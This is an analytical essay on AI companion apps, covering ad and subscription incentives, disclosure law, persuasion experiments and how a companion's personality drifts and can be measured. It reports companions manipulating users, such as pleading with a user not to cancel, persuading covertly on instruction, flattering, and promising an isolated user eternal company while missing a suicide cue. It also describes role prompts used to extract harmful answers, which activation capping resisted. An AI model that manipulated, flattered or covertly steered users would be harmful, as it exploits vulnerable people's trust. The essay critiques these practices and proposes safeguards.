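Adverts appear below ChatGPT's replies on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, excludes them from the Plus, Pro and Business plans and from accounts the company identifies as belonging to under-18s. When choosing an advert, the system considers its relevance and the advertiser's bid. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model uses several turns of the conversation to work out what the user wants.

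OpenAI, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, also lists past chats among the things it matches adverts to. It tells users that it draws on information from outside the current conversation only when they have personalisation switched on, and that advertisers never see their chats, memories or personal details. So what a user confides can affect which adverts she sees, even though the advertiser doesn't learn what she wrote. Search Engine Land reports that Assad Awan, an OpenAI executive, has said chats about health, politics and other sensitive topics won't carry adverts. Whether a conversation about loneliness counts as sensitive will depend on how OpenAI defines the category and how well its software applies that definition.

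OpenAI also promises that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If it keeps that promise, ChatGPT won't recommend a brand of antidepressant tea because somebody paid for it. But the promise is about the content of answers, and OpenAI still has an incentive to prolong conversations, because each further reply is another place for an advert. Users on the Free plan can turn adverts off, but they then get fewer messages a day, which is a serious drawback for someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for company.

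Claypool reports that Meta and Snap, which both offer chatbots in their social apps, have announced plans to use chat data for commercial purposes such as targeted advertising.

### Do subscriptions remove the conflict?

A provider that charges a flat fee earns the same from a short conversation as from a long one, so it has no direct reason to keep the user talking, and it has no advertiser to please. The farewell audit offers slight support for this. The three apps that carried adverts (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) responded manipulatively to 43% of farewells overall, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI, which had no adverts. However, Chai had the lowest rate of all five, and with so few apps the difference could easily be due to chance.

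Subscription apps still have a conflict of interest when a user wants to cancel. Nomi has no games, levels or shop, and mainly offers paying users more of the relationship. When the Dublin researchers told the companions that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". HiWaifu's character, on the app with the most intrusive adverts, sent a mildly reproachful message and walked away. These are single messages, but they fit the incentive. A subscription business depends on the user's attachment for its income, and a companion that handles a goodbye gracefully every evening could still make cancelling feel like abandoning someone.

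Subscriptions also let a provider charge for keeping a companion the same. Claypool notes that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users after people attached to the model protested.

Few providers rely on a flat fee alone, and all five of the Dublin apps also sell in-app currency. The subscribers who find it hardest to leave may be the ones who most need a provider to act in their interests. A Harvard case study that Claypool cites describes internal research at Replika, which found that heavy users tended to be dealing with problems such as bipolar disorder, terminal illness, divorce or job loss.

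## What should a companion disclose about its maker's interests, and does disclosure work?

Suppose a companion called Wren tells a user about a winter coat she would love, which costs 300 embers in the app's currency. The user might not realise that software wrote the message, or that the provider instructed the model to mention items from its shop. The user almost certainly doesn't know that the provider chose this version of the model because people who talked to it spent more and cancelled less.

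The provider would need three disclosures to tell her all this. AI-identity disclosure means telling users that they are talking to software. Sales disclosure means telling them when a message is a sales prompt or when somebody paid for it. Incentive disclosure means telling them which goals the provider tunes the product towards, such as renewals or spending. People often call all three "transparency", so a provider that displays "Wren is an AI" above every chat can look open without revealing anything about its interests.

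### What the law requires

The rules on AI identity are the clearest. Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve American state laws on companion chatbots require providers to tell users, clearly and conspicuously, that they are communicating with an AI. Some require this at the start of an interaction, others require repeated or persistent notices during long conversations, and several are stricter for minors. Washington's law also requires providers to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age, while several other states require this only for minors.

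Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. It took effect even though penalties for high-risk AI were on hold, as Fadilpašić reported in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (2026). Article 50 doesn't prescribe a particular notice, and it makes an exception where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are interacting with an AI. A provider that advertises an "AI girlfriend" could argue that its users need no further notice.

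For sales messages, users have to rely mainly on general consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, and it covers conduct before, during and after a purchase. Under Article 7, a trader misleads consumers if it hides the commercial intent of a practice, the context doesn't make that intent apparent, and this is likely to change what the average consumer decides. Wren's provider could reply that a price in embers makes the intent apparent. It would have more difficulty defending the practice if Wren said she was always cold two days before the coat went on sale.

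The directive may also cover some attempts to keep people chatting. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that under an interpretation already in use, continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Under that interpretation, a misleading reply that stopped someone from logging off could be unlawful even if she bought nothing. A court would still have to accept that a sentence the model generated was the provider's commercial practice. A report that a Sciences Po law clinic produced with BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, concludes that the directive lacks force online because its approach is outdated.

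American federal law prohibits deceptive practices, including omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides apply this to recommendations, so an endorser should disclose any link with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect. If a clothing brand paid Lantern, Wren's provider, to have her praise its coats, users would need to know. It's less clear that Lantern has to label Wren's praise for Lantern's own subscription, since most people can guess that Lantern benefits.

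None of these laws expressly requires a provider to publish what it tunes a companion for. A provider would risk a deception claim in either jurisdiction if it advertised a companion as caring only about the user's happiness while selecting models by renewal rate, but a provider that made no such promise might be safe. Privacy law comes a little closer to requiring disclosure. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in May 2025, and BEUC lists an insufficient privacy policy among the reasons. But a privacy policy explains what a company does with data, so a user could read a good one without learning that the company tunes its companion to be clingy.

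### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would start to apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

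Two of the proposal's new duties concern sales disclosure. The first would require influencers to mark each promotional message as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". It fits companions badly because the proposal defines influencers as traders who use their popularity with an audience. Wren is not a trader and has no audience beyond her user. The second duty, which fits companions much better, would require traders to show the real-money value of anything they price in a virtual currency that users buy. The coat, for example, would need a price in euros.

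The proposal deals with steering mainly by prohibiting it. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the trader's business model, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. A button that hides the way to cancel would plainly count as part of an interface, but it is uncertain whether a tearful message from Wren would. For companions, that may be the most important question about the article.

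### A worked disclosure for an invented app

Because the law leaves incentive disclosure largely to the provider, a standard has to specify what to disclose and when. Suppose Lantern charges £9.99 a month, sells embers at £4.99 for 500 and carries no adverts. Every few months it tests several versions of its model and keeps the one whose users renew most often. It could tell users the following.

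| When | Wording |
|---|---|
| Before sign-up | "Wren is an AI character. We earn money from subscriptions and from embers, which you buy with real money. We choose between versions of Wren partly by how many users renew, which could make her less likely to suggest that you take a break or cancel. We don't show adverts." |
| At the point of sale | "Winter coat for Wren: 300 embers (about £2.99). Wren will treat you the same whether or not you buy it." |
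| Inside the conversation | "Offer from Lantern: we've added winter clothes to the shop. Wren didn't write this message." |
| When the user asks, "Does your company earn more if I stay?" | "Yes. Lantern gets £9.99 for each month you stay subscribed, and more if you buy embers. A longer chat tonight doesn't change what you pay for your subscription, but people who chat more tend to buy more embers. Lantern also chooses between versions of me partly by how many people renew. You can cancel in Settings." |

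The sign-up notice should appear before the user creates her character, while she has nothing to lose by leaving. It should name the measure that the provider uses. "We use your data to improve your experience" would be true of almost any app, and she couldn't learn from it what the product is designed to encourage. Lantern can't work out how its renewal target affected a particular reply, but it can disclose the target. If it later changes the target or starts showing adverts, it should tell existing users inside the app before the change, since few of them will reread a sign-up page.

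Lantern can work out the price in pounds shown at the point of sale with simple arithmetic, but it has to design the product to keep its promise about Wren's behaviour. An avatar that looks pleased by gifts, as Replika's does, would break that promise. Lantern makes the offer inside the conversation in a box that looks different from Wren's messages, and Wren doesn't bring up the shop herself. A provider that let its character sell things would have to put a label in the message itself, before the sales talk begins.

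Disclosure is easiest to get wrong when a user asks the companion directly how its maker makes money. The model has no access to the company's accounts, so unless someone gives it the facts, it will generate an answer that fits its character. "I don't care about money, I only care about you" would be warm and seriously misleading. "I don't know how the company makes money" might be true of the model, but the provider knows and chose not to include the answer. Lantern therefore has to put the facts in the system prompt, update them whenever prices or targets change, and tell the model to drop any role-play that would distort them.

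In *Ads that Talk Back (2024)*, a study of personalised adverts in chatbot answers, about 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising, including "are you advertising products to me?" One accused it of being a paid spokesbot.

An honest answer will spoil the experience for some users, and it might be painful for someone who asks at a low moment whether Wren only talks to her for money. The provider can let the companion answer gently, and the companion doesn't need to bring up renewal rates unprompted when a user is grieving. But if she sincerely asks and the truth would hurt, that is a sign that she had been relying on something false.

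### Do people notice adverts in chatbot answers?

Many people don't notice adverts in a chatbot's answers even when a label marks them. *Ads that Talk Back* tested a label modelled on the one Google uses for sponsored search results. Of the 60 participants whose chatbot displayed the label, 27 noticed it, 4 clicked on it for more information and 29 did neither.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether labels change what people choose. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books in a real Kindle catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others chatted with an assistant running on one of five leading models. The assistant either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or tried to persuade people to choose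 one. In one version, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those books "Sponsored". In another, they told the model to hide what it was doing.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
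| Chat with active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Active persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Active persuasion with instructions to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Accuracy here means the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot persuaded without a label, only 22.3% of participants reported any steering, though those who did could usually tell which book it was promoting.

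The warning and labels roughly doubled accuracy but lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the labels didn't come close to cancelling the persuasion. After the experiment, the researchers told everyone which books were sponsored and let them swap their book for a dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about five points, with an equal drop among people who had seen the labels all along. This suggests that some of them hadn't fully taken in the labels.

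Choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision, and some participants may have been happy to take a sponsored one. The assistant was also new to them. A companion that someone has used for a year could have more influence, or the user could know its habits well enough to discount them. We can't tell from this experiment which is more likely.

### Disclosing the goal works better

An experiment on political persuasion gives more encouraging results for incentive disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Only the disclosure differed between groups. One group saw none, a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method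 and an instruction not to reveal its goal.

Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points when people saw the instructions. People who saw the instructions also argued back more and rated the chatbot about five points colder, but they weren't significantly angrier and didn't leave sooner. They sent slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure.

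It's not obvious why the political disclosure worked when the "Sponsored" labels hardly did. Salvi and colleagues had also warned people that the chatbot would promote things, so a warning alone can't explain the difference. The political disclosure was much more specific, and learning that a chatbot had been told to conceal its goal would put most people on their guard. People may also mind less when a chatbot steers them towards a novel than when it tries to influence their politics. If specificity explains the difference, Lantern's sentence about choosing models by renewal rate should work better than a general statement that it is a commercial company.

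Both experiments measured a single conversation, and neither tested a companion's plea for the user to stay. Disclosing incentives might also help there, since De Freitas found that hints of one more thing work less well on people who perceive manipulation. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect to weaken as people get used to the notice, and a companion's user might see it hundreds of times. They also point out that the disclosure depends on what the company chooses to report, and conclude that it should be binding and open to audit. They suggest modelling it on the EU's rules on political advertising, which require adverts to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main targeting criteria.

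### Reminders that a companion isn't human

The AI label in that experiment failed because it told participants something they already knew, as such reminders do for most adults. When asked whom they had talked to, 98–99% of participants in every group, including those who had seen no label, said an AI chatbot. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

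Some people don't know they are talking to an AI, though, and the consequences can be severe. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) cites Reuters' account of a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot. It had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York. The chatbot's claim would have contradicted any notice above the chat, so Washington's rule against claiming to be human addresses this kind of case more directly than a reminder does.

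Disclosing that a companion is an AI also matters when people can't otherwise tell. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI outdid humans at building closeness in emotional conversations, but only when it was labelled as human. This is a good reason to tell people at the start that they are talking to an AI. It is much weaker evidence on whether to remind someone after six months with a companion she chose from an app store.

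The main argument against repetition is that it could spoil something valuable. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, by Banks and Li (October 2026), reported an experiment with 46 people recruited at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. Before a 15-minute chat with a Replika character called Jackie, half the participants read that she had a warm personality "based on their deep mind and emotion". The rest read that she simulated social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it". Everyone then rated how good a companion Jackie could be.

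Ratings were low overall, but people who had read about a mind gave Jackie higher scores for connection (a sense of being together and in tune), a medium-sized effect. The description did not clearly affect whether people thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. Banks and Li suggest that reminders could similarly convey that a companion has no mind, and so reduce benefits that people get from companions. They say it might be better to leave users' uncertainty alone, and cite Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), who warn that such reminders can be risky.

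The experiment gives this worry only weak support. It had no group that read a neutral description, so it's unclear whether denying a mind lowered the ratings or asserting one raised them. Checks on whether participants had absorbed the descriptions were inconclusive. Only two participants regularly used a companion, and nobody received a reminder during the chat. "Jackie has no mind or emotion" is a much stronger statement than "Jackie is an AI", and a provider can say the second without taking a position on the first.

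The case for frequently reminding adults that a companion is an AI is weak. The hourly notice in the model law by Winters and colleagues would interrupt a long conversation several times to tell most users what they already know, and it might hurt a lonely person at a bad moment. A clear statement at the start, a truthful answer to anyone who asks and a ban on claiming to be human would achieve most of what reminders are meant to do. A further reminder makes sense when a user seems confused, for instance if he asks for the companion's address so that he can visit.

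Luria argues that humanlike cues encourage a sense of connection whatever people know, and proposes removing cues such as simulated typing, claims to remember and statements like "I also feel that way sometimes". This would reduce false impressions more than a notice would. But if the sense that a companion has a mind is part of its appeal, as Banks and Li suggest, removing these cues would also take away much of what informed adults want from it.

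### Disclose the practice or ban it?

Disclosure is cheap and leaves adults free to choose. ITIF recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls for children's use of chatbots, and regards blanket bans as a mistake carried over from social media policy. But disclosure depends on users to protect themselves, which is hard for someone who already loves the product. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, similarly argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission's proposal as a whole still leaves too much responsibility with users. If Lange is right, the provider keeps its obligations even when a user reads and understands everything.

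Australia's government has proposed banning chatbots that seek to create "emotional intimacy", and critics have called the plan Orwellian, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. A ban this broad would come close to banning companion AI altogether, because many adults want intimacy from a companion.

The EU's AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. In its report, BEUC objects that this threshold often excludes psychological harm, and that a separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers age, disability and social or economic situation but not loneliness or grief. The Digital Fairness Act would use a broader test of vulnerability that includes any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, which could cover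 someone recently bereaved.

The Commission wants to regulate the relationship itself when the user is a minor. Its proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 would require providers of both companions and general chatbots to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for a harm that may take months to appear. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. DSA Observatory (2026), a researchers' group, had suggested a more general rule that would treat exploiting people's digital vulnerability as a breach of the professional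 diligence every trader owes.

Narrow bans avoid most of these difficulties, and the book experiment is a good reason to ban selling in character. Leaving out the sales talk reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book about six times as much as labelling it did. The rule is also easy to state: the character doesn't promote anything that the provider or an advertiser sells.

Pleas to stay are harder to define, because "I'll miss you" may be the affection a user is paying for. One workable rule is that once she starts to cancel or delete her account, the app handles the process and the character says nothing to discourage her. Labeling the pleas instead would make little sense, because if Lantern had to mark Wren's tears as a retention message, it would be admitting that it shouldn't have sent them.

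That leaves the provider's interest in renewals, which no law could remove without abolishing subscriptions. Incentive disclosure is most useful here, and people other than users can act on it. Once Lantern states that it selects models by renewal rate and not by the number of messages users send, a journalist can compare it with other apps, and a regulator that finds message counts in Lantern's training targets can pursue it for a false statement.

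## What makes a companion's personality change, and can the change be measured?

A provider can't keep a companion's personality stable without knowing what changes it. Suppose Wren has turned curt and stopped mentioning the user's sister. Lantern may have replaced the model, edited a line of the system prompt or tightened a filter. Or it may have changed nothing, and the conversation may have grown very long. These causes can look the same to the user, but they need different remedies.

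### Changes that happen during use

Persona drift is a gradual, unannounced and usually unintended movement away from a companion's starting character. As a conversation grows, Wren's character description makes up a shrinking share of the text the model receives. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes one common explanation, attention decay, in which the description has less and less influence on each reply. Training that rewards agreeable answers may add to the effect, making a blunt or scatterbrained character more pleasant and more ordinary.

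*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) found that a voice assistant for older adults drifted from its assigned job in 160 of 449 sessions. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of the assistant's turns that showed drift rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two thirds of the way through. This kind of drift isn't quite the same as a change in personality.

Memory causes a different kind of change. A model can only take in so much text, so the software has to shorten the history. It may drop the oldest messages, or replace them with a summary and later summarise the summary. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the result summarization drift, in which each pass loses rare details until only a generic version of the history remains. According to *AgentMemBench* (2026), numbers and dates are affected most. Wren's summary might keep the fact that the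 user argues with her sister but lose the nickname and the joke about the ferry. Wren would then sound less familiar with the user, even though the character description hasn't changed.

Recent requests can also lose their effect. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that compressing the history weakened the influence of recent events on what software agents did next. If companions behave similarly, Wren might go back to teasing a user who asked her to stop yesterday.

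### Changes the provider makes

Replacing the model can change a companion's personality even if the prompt and memories stay the same. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns. The debates began similarly across models, but each model gradually settled into its own style, even when the researchers didn't assign sides. People don't talk like debating models, but the result suggests that a replacement could sound like the old companion for the first few messages and then drift away from it as the conversation continues.

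Providers don't always foresee how updates will affect a model's personality. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI reversed the update after a week. When GPT-5 arrived that August, users complained that it couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o.

Editing the system prompt is a smaller change, but it can affect more than tone. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a prompt asking for warmth in every reply lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on a trivia test from 0.73 to 0.62. The same prompt raised a Llama model's maths score from 0.39 to 0.65 and halved its medical reasoning score. A prompt that Lantern has tuned for one model may therefore have quite different effects on another.

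A tighter filter blocks or replaces some replies without changing the model or the prompt, so the companion's personality changes suddenly and only on certain subjects. Wren might talk about work as usual, then answer a sad or sexual message with a stock paragraph. If that paragraph stays in the conversation history, the model may imitate it, and Wren's replies on other subjects could become stiff too.

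Finally, a router may switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example when a message looks emotional. The new model then has to continue a transcript written in another model's style. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) roughly tested the effect of this, using one very long coding session and 23 models from ten organisations. Each model answered short, unrelated questions after the session and after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of the 23 models, the session shifted answers away from the usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a three-point scale. For example, a model that normally denies having preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. The shift often appeared at the earliest point measured, and summarising the session didn't reliably remove it.

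An inherited transcript therefore influences the new model's manner, which should make a switch between models less abrupt. But the new model also has its own tendencies, so the user may end up with a mixture that neither model would have produced alone.

### A simple measure of drift

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask a simulated character fixed questions before a conversation and again as it goes on. One is "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" They put the later questions to a separate copy, so that asking doesn't disturb the conversation. Another program, an embedding model, turns each answer into a list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings should produce lists that point in similar directions. If *u* is the list for the first answer and *v* the list for the current one, then

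drift = 1 − cos(*u*, *v*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 0 when the lists point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation.

Suppose Wren's first answer gives *u* = (2, 1, 2), and her answer after 20 messages gives *v* = (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each list has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89, and the drift is 0.11. Her answer after 200 messages gives (−1, 2, 2), which also has length 3. The sum with *u* is −2 + 2 + 4 = 4, so the cosine is 4/9 and the drift is 0.56.

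Whether 0.11 is large depends on how much Wren's answers normally vary. Luo and Laban found that when GPT-4o-mini played both speakers, conversations with the same persona were about 0.09 apart and those with different personas were about 0.50 apart. By that standard, Wren still had the same personality after 20 messages but a different one after 200. However, the same-persona distance rose to 0.34 when DeepSeek's model played the other speaker, and these figures compare whole conversations, not single answers. Lantern would need to establish its own baseline for Wren.

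The measure can also register a change in wording as a change in character. Wren might say one day that long walks keep her going, and another day that she's happiest outdoors before anyone else is up, though her character hasn't changed. Luo and Laban assume that paraphrasing barely changes an embedding, which is only roughly true. Missing a real change is a worse error. Wren could repeat word for word that she values honesty after she has started flattering the user.

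Other automatic scores can fail in more basic ways. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) gave GPT-5 a warmth score of zero and treated this as support for users' complaints. The replies it scored averaged eight characters, so the most likely explanation for the zero is a fault in the test.

### Stable self-descriptions, fading behaviour

In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues exposed another weakness of asking a character about itself. They told seven models to play people with different degrees of ADHD, which psychologists can rate with matching questionnaires for the person and for an observer. Each model held an 18-turn conversation with a neutral partner and filled in the questionnaire about itself at three points. Three of the models also acted as observers and rated the behaviour in every conversation, including their own, without seeing the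 character's instructions.

For the characters with strong ADHD, the self-ratings hardly changed, from 28.2 to 28.4 on a 36-point scale, while the observers' ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The models kept describing the character correctly but acted it out less and less. The decline was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and largest for GPT 5.1.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues mention some more ordinary explanations for the fading. The conversation may have moved to subjects where ADHD shows less, and the observers were judging longer and longer texts. The later experiment by Leins and colleagues avoids the length problem because its judges saw only the latest four turns. It used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the fading was much larger. With no correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale over 28 turns. A change of subject could still account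 for part of that drop.

Both studies used a clinical condition as the persona, so warmth or humour may fade at a different rate. Both also used models as judges, although five psychologists who rated 20 texts for the earlier study largely agreed with the models. Despite these limits, a provider that checks Wren only by asking her who she is could easily miss the change that her users notice.

### The Assistant Axis

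*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks for a model's character in its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text, rather than in its words. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role, using only the replies that were in character, and did the same for the model's ordinary assistant manner. Subtracting the average of the roles from the assistant average gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character.

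They then ran conversations with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness. The messages that moved them included emotional confessions and demands to describe what being an AI feels like. Companions presumably get many messages of both kinds. A model's position depended mostly on the latest message, so a practical question could bring it back.

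Harmful replies were more common far from the assistant end, but distance isn't harmful in itself, since an angel and a demon are about equally far away. In one conversation, a simulated user was cutting off everyone else. Qwen 3 32B promised to be with them forever and missed a possible reference to suicide.

To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues set a floor under the model's position, a method they call activation capping:

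*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it, and *τ* is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and the position becomes 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activations stay the same.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to extract harmful answers. It did not measurably lower scores on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the isolated user, the capped model still offered comfort but encouraged contact with other people. The evidence comes from fairly small models without reasoning training, and from simulated users.

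Capping has a drawback for companions that those tests couldn't detect. Wren isn't supposed to be the default assistant, and on a closely related measure the "romantic" was among the roles least like Gemma's assistant. Capping could therefore make Wren safer by making her less like the character she is meant to be. A provider could perhaps find a direction for Wren's personality and keep the model near it, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

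The two kinds of drift may also change a personality in opposite ways. In the ADHD studies an assigned character faded and apparently became more ordinary, whereas here the ordinary character became stranger. Wren could become bland over a long chat about work and overly intense when the user is upset, and capping would only help with the intensity.

### Did newer GPT models lose their empathy?

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, many users said its successors lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 ten-turn conversations on subjects such as grief, panic and romantic attachment to an AI. Each model went through each conversation five times, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

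| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were no larger than chance would produce. The newer models were better at noticing danger and somewhat more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. GPT-4o's crisis scores varied about twice as much as GPT-5-mini's, and some of its replies to a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm were very poor, which its average score did not show.

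Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's unevenness produced a few strikingly good replies, which people remembered. That's possible, but the study didn't test anyone's memory. It also didn't test the full GPT-5 or the ChatGPT app, and the scoring tool belongs to the first author's company and hasn't been checked against human experts. These results don't fully support the conclusion that "no empathy was lost."

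The users may have noticed something that an empathy score doesn't measure. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 in a small set of conversations where users signalled that they didn't want solutions. GPT-5 nearly always acknowledged the distress, but then moved on to solving the problem more often than GPT-4.1 did. Someone who wanted company could reasonably call that colder, even if the opening sentence was just as kind.

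### A before-and-after test for an update

A useful test of an update therefore needs several scores. Suppose Lantern wants to move Wren to a new model. It keeps a frozen copy of the old version, with its prompt, filter and a set of sample memories, and changes only the model in the new version. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that changing the model and the prompt together is the riskiest kind of update, because it's hard to know which caused a problem.

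Lantern then writes a fixed set of conversations, some long enough for drift to appear, and groups them by whether they test tone, memory, values or safety. *CASPER* (2026) cites research in favour of judging groups of related tests, because single answers vary too much and one overall score hides too much detail. The scoring shouldn't require identical wording. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends checking whether answers break set constraints, for example by weakening a refusal or introducing a new factual error.

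The most important comparison is between the old version and itself. Lantern runs the old version 40 times, randomly splits the runs into two halves and measures the gap between their averages. It repeats the split many times to find the gap that only 5% of splits exceed. Then it compares 20 runs of the new version with 20 of the old. The results might look like this, using invented numbers.

| What is tested | Score | Ordinary gap, old against old | Change, old to new |
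|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Warmth from 1 to 10, rated by people who don't know which version they are reading | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Memory | Share of stored facts that Wren uses correctly | 4 points | −1 point |
| Values | Share of dilemmas in which her advice fits her character description | 5 points | −3 points |
| Safety | Share of simulated emergencies in which she follows the crisis protocol | 3 points | +8 points |

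The new Wren is noticeably less warm and handles emergencies better. The test found no change in her memory or values beyond ordinary variation, though it could have missed a small one. Lantern can now try to restore her warmth without losing the safety gain, or at least tell users accurately what to expect.

Without the old-against-old comparison, Lantern would overestimate the changes. In *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), GPT-5.5's personality scores moved by an average of 0.064 when researchers only repeated the questionnaire, and by 0.100 after the persona went through a life event and reflected on it. Well over half of the apparent effect therefore occurred without any event. Lantern should also run both versions on the same days. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, perhaps because of an unseen change.

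Averages aren't enough for safety, as GPT-4o's replies to the 17-year-old show, so Lantern should also check the worst runs and each turn. A fixed set of tests can only find what its writers thought to look for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) tries to address this limitation by searching for differences between models. Lantern could do a simpler version by giving people pairs of unlabelled conversations and asking them what has changed.

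### Without access to the model's internals

Providers that rent their model can't read or cap its activations. They can still run the whole before-and-after test, because it needs only the model's replies, and they can reduce drift by adding text to the conversation.

Leins and colleagues compared several ways of slowing personality drift. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22–27%, and resending the full character description slowed it by 35–38%. The best method used a second model, which compared the character's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a short, specific correction. This slowed the drift by 87%, though the score still fell from 26.6 to 18.9 over the whole conversation, partly because of drift before the first correction. Waiting until drift appeared worked no better overall than sending reminders on a fixed schedule.

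For a companion, the second model would have to read intimate conversations, and users should know that it does. It would also need an up-to-date description of the character. Otherwise, whenever a user asked for a change, it would treat the change as drift and undo it.

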